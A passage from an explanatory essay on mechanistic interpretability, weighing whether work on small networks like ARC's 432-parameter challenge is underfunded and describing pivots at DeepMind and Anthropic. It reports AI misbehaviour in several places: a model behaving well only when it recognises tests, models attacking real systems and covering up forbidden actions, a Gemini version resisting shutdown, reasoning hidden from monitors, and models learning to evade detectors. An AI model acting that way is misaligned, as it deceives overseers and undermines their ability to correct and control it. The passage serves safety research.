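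The evidence since then is mixed. ARC's approach to its 10-parameter network carried over to the one with 32, and the study of modular addition led to explanations of other group operations. But the 432-parameter network needed a different approach, and researchers still disagree about the details of modular addition. There are still too few well-understood examples to meet Christiano's condition.

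### What gets published and noticed

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao describes an incentive that could explain why careful work is rare. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of. One demanding test replaces a model's activations with the values that people's explanations predict, then checks whether the model performs as well as before.

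A test that every method fails completely cannot show which one is closest to succeeding. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. But a circuit that passes a slightly stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier circuits, and Gao says nobody wants to write a paper about it. Gao proposes that the field give much more credit for rigour.

Reporting habits can also make weak results look better than they are. Replacing the activations at one point in a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them makes the model worse at predicting text. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, it then usually does only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Almost all papers on autoencoders report this damage as a simple difference in loss, which hides how serious it is.

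The same difference in loss means more when the loss is already low. Suppose a model's loss can never fall below 1, and halving the amount above 1 takes 100 times as much computation. Lowering the loss from 2 to 1.5 then takes 100 times as much computation, but lowering it from 5 to 4.5 takes only about 2.4 times as much. Bushnaq helped develop parameter decomposition, a rival to autoencoders, but this criticism applies to any method judged by a difference in loss.

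Despite the incentive Gao describes, researchers sometimes publish strict tests that their own methods fail. The team that decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters reported that a long search for parts to remove could ruin the model's predictions, although removing parts at random would have made the method look much better.

Bold claims about large models can attract far more attention than careful work on small ones. When Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons in large models have one main job, Dean Ball of OpenAI said the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Gao, considered the essay only fine. But people outside the field can influence which projects get funding, and they may find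 it hard to tell a broad claim based on a lenient test from a narrow claim based on a strict one.

### How much money there is

Estimates of the field's size are rough. In Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full-time. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda the same year, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Both could be right if many of those hundreds are students or work on it part-time.

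Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts worldwide spending on the field at $50–100 million a year, though this is best read as an order of magnitude. For comparison, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that includes $500 billion in deals for computing power.

| Date | Item | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Full-time interpretability researchers, by Goodfire's guess | under 150 |
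| Undated | Yearly spending on interpretability | $50–100 million |
| April 2025 | Goodfire's funding round | $50 million |
| February 2026 | Valuation of Goodfire | $1.25 billion |
| 2026 | Anthropic's deals for computing power | $500 billion |

Even spread over ten years, Anthropic's deals would come to $50 billion a year, or 500 to 1,000 times the estimate for all interpretability research. But this comparison has little bearing on small networks, because AI development needs enormous amounts of computing power and work on small networks needs almost none. Nearly all the cost of studying ARC's 432-parameter network is for people's time.

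The estimated yearly spending comes to about $330,000 to $670,000 for each of 150 researchers. At that rate, ten people could spend a year on ARC's networks for $3–7 million, about a tenth of Goodfire's 2025 funding round. The table doesn't show how much already goes to such work, but its figures suggest that the field could afford a serious attempt if funders and researchers wanted one.

In its essay, Goodfire calls for "radically more investment" in interpretability, which would benefit it as a company in the field. It argues that the subject is young and that researchers have better access to neural networks than biologists have to living things, since they can record every activation and repeat any experiment. This is a reason to expect progress from more interpretability work in general, but not a reason to study small networks in particular. The essay's goals are to explain, debug and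 deliberately design the most capable models.

### The case for spending less

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that the field has already had enough money to prove itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars over about 15 years with almost no return. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

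- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. A 2020 study found that one such method gave almost the same maps after researchers had set some of the network's layers to random values.
- In the language model BERT, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different collection of text, it responded most strongly to other kinds.
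- In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts involved in one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind researchers gave lower priority in March 2025, and conclude that funders should reduce their support and plan as if the approach will fail.

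This record is strong evidence against partial explanations of large models. It is much weaker evidence about ARC's proposal, because none of these projects tried to understand a small network completely. ARC could even cite the Chinchilla study in its favour, as an example of months spent partly understanding an extremely complex model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models may be too complex to explain briefly. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind may have to fit into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such a short explanation existed, they say, it would suggest that a much simpler model could do the same job. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following every molecule.

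This is a strong argument against the possibility of a single short account of a whole language model. But it cannot explain why ARC failed to understand 432 weights, which take up less than two kilobytes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, objects to the comparison with natural systems because people designed and built neural networks, which are closed and deterministic. It argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding.

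Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack. Their essay is partly an argument for this competing approach, which Hendrycks has worked on. Representation engineering would not satisfy ARC, because someone can find a pattern that makes a model more honest without being able to deduce how often the model will still lie.

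### Laboratories that changed direction

Some of the field's leaders have also moved away from trying to understand networks fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks they could test on current models.

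Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. Anthropic's researchers took one prompt suggesting a test and another suggesting a real user, and subtracted the model's activations on the second from those on the first. The result was a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that roughly represented "this is a test". When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

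The researchers needed only a pair of prompts and very little understanding of the model. Directions found with sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the years of work behind them. The day after the announcement, Nanda said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this problem.

The example also shows what partial understanding can miss. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that the vector might contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened. A good explanation of how the model uses the vector could settle the question.

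The team gives technical and practical reasons for changing direction. It had made disappointing progress towards full understanding, and obstacles such as self-repair remained. It also thought transformative AI might arrive within two to five years, so it especially valued work that would help in that time. It had learned little from its first six months of research on autoencoders in 2024, when it tried to make their reconstructions more accurate without knowing how accurate they needed to be. It learned much more after it began testing what autoencoders could be used for.

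To avoid repeating that mistake, the team now aims to stop and reconsider open-ended research after about two weeks. Researchers can continue if they see signs of progress, but they should look for an objective task to check their findings. ARC's 432-parameter challenge is objective, but the team also wants tasks that contribute to making advanced AI safe. That is harder to show for a network that finds the second-largest number in a list.

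The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether this amounts to giving up, and accepts that it is abandoning complete reverse engineering as a goal. It says it cannot rule out success "with time and investment", but thinks one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. It finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on complete reverse engineering, but thinks curiosity-driven research in general is probably over-represented because many researchers enjoy it most.

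Other people's career decisions are consistent with this. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a researcher calls explaining modular addition "cool", but only insofar as the lessons carry over to questions such as what a model's goals are. A commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* defends interpretability as basic science but agrees that too many junior researchers are probably choosing it. Interpretability could therefore attract too many people overall and still have too few working on small networks to a strict standard.

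A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The company's interpretability team had historically focused on a long-term plan to understand networks fully, but over the past year it had shifted substantially towards research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of detail.

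Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability for its current safety work. Claude and other AI models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often wanted to know what a model was thinking at the time. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

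This weakens one of the DeepMind team's arguments for simple methods. When a version of Google's Gemini resisted being shut down, the team found the reason by reading what the model had written. The instructions had left it unclear whether the model should finish its task first, and it always complied after the researchers clarified them. This kind of investigation is less reliable if the model never writes down the important reasoning. Anthropic responds by monitoring activations, which requires looking inside the model but not understanding all of it.

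Customers also want practical results. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI. Their main task includes monitoring and debugging training runs.

These decisions draw skilled people away from small networks, so the choice of goal probably slows progress towards full understanding. But slow progress was also one reason the DeepMind team chose a different goal, so its decision is not independent evidence that the field tried too little.

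### What full understanding could add

Gao published the case for ambitious interpretability four days after DeepMind's announcement. One of Gao's arguments is that a model's external behaviour is often consistent with more than one explanation, for example when the model may be scheming. Gao draws an analogy with debugging, where a programmer can either print a few values at a time and guess, or use a debugger to see everything the program is doing and discover several wrong assumptions at once.

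Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better idea of when it might stop working. The DeepMind team agrees this argument has some force, but thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's.

A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" means. If it means that one person could answer any question about a model without relying on another system, the commenter thought it unattainable, because no person can hold all the detail a model has learned from the world. Plenty of time for each question would not solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could make it wrong.

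A more modest goal is an answer that is much more reliable than other methods can give, though not certain. The commenter had once been more hopeful about reaching it, but thought that self-repair and parts that suppress one another made it hard in practice. At that point, the commenter also saw little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue.

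Gao anticipates some of this, admitting in the post that full understanding has no watertight definition and that the goal may be impossible. But Gao argues that the lack of a perfect definition isn't holding researchers back now, since they are nowhere near passing the tests they already have. In the discussion, Gao added only that the post was a personal opinion and did not necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team.

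The distinction between ambitious and pragmatic research can be blurred. ARC has the ambitious goal of using all the structure in a network, but it takes the pragmatic approach of mostly trying to match sampling instead of meeting its own stricter standard.

Another commenter gave a stronger reason to want deep understanding. If developers train a model until a detector for bad intentions stops reacting, the model may learn to hide its intentions, so the detector becomes less useful the more they rely on it. Someone who understood the model better could find the cause of the problem and correct it directly. The commenter thought deeper methods might also be harder to fool, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

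The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious methods by how well they do on useful tasks. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that interpretability then has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources. Projects will survive if they beat these methods, whether or not they produce any understanding. For example, the steering vector would beat a complete explanation that took ten years to find, although the explanation might also answer many other questions.

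A commenter on DeepMind's announcement went further and argued that people can rarely predict the use of a major discovery. The commenter said Newton or Darwin might have chosen other work if they had considered only research likely to be useful within ten years. Someone replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team partly agrees with both and would like some researchers to follow their curiosity. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had already disagreed about whether research needs a detailed plan for being useful.

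### What more money should achieve

More money for research on small networks would mostly pay for skilled work. If the main obstacle is a lack of such work, the money should soon lead to full explanations, each found faster than the last. It should instead lead to many partial findings, but no estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy that competes with sampling, if the main obstacle is the difficulty of the problem.

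The number of researchers in the field has risen from a handful to hundreds since 2020, yet ARC's limit for something close to full understanding is still 32 parameters. If ARC is right, few of the newcomers worked on small networks, so their failure to explain one is weak evidence that the problem is hard.

Extra work would not help much if researchers repeated ARC's case-by-case method. With 16 neurons, each number in the list multiplies the upper limit on the number of cases by about 1,400 on average, so a thousand times as much work might let researchers handle lists only one number longer. Money can help only if the researchers it pays for find a way to avoid most of the cases.

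AI systems can now try many such ideas cheaply. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes a system that Anthropic reported on in August 2026. The system searches the literature, proposes a way to train a model out of some bad behaviour, tries it and keeps what works. It improved results on all ten kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic tested, without reducing the models' general ability.

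This was not interpretability research, and it depended on having a score for each kind of misbehaviour. Gao's strictest tests would give such a system no signal for improvement, because every attempt would score zero. ARC's challenge suits it better, because a program can score every attempt and even a small improvement would be visible.

ARC's contest on random networks, which offered cash prizes and drew heavy use of AI agents, comes close to testing whether a lack of funding holds the field back. Entrants made rapid progress, but nobody has reported similar success with the trained network. This suggests that cheap labour is not enough when the relationships that training creates are unknown. But the comparison is unfair, because ARC's post about the trained network mentions no prize, and nobody has published how much AI labour was used on it.

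A prize for the 432-parameter network would be a much better trial and would cost little compared with what the field already spends. If many well-equipped teams failed, it would be hard to keep blaming a lack of effort. If an AI agent succeeded, ARC would have its research breakthrough even if the method was too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a method would still leave the network unexplained for Gao, who wants circuits that people can understand.
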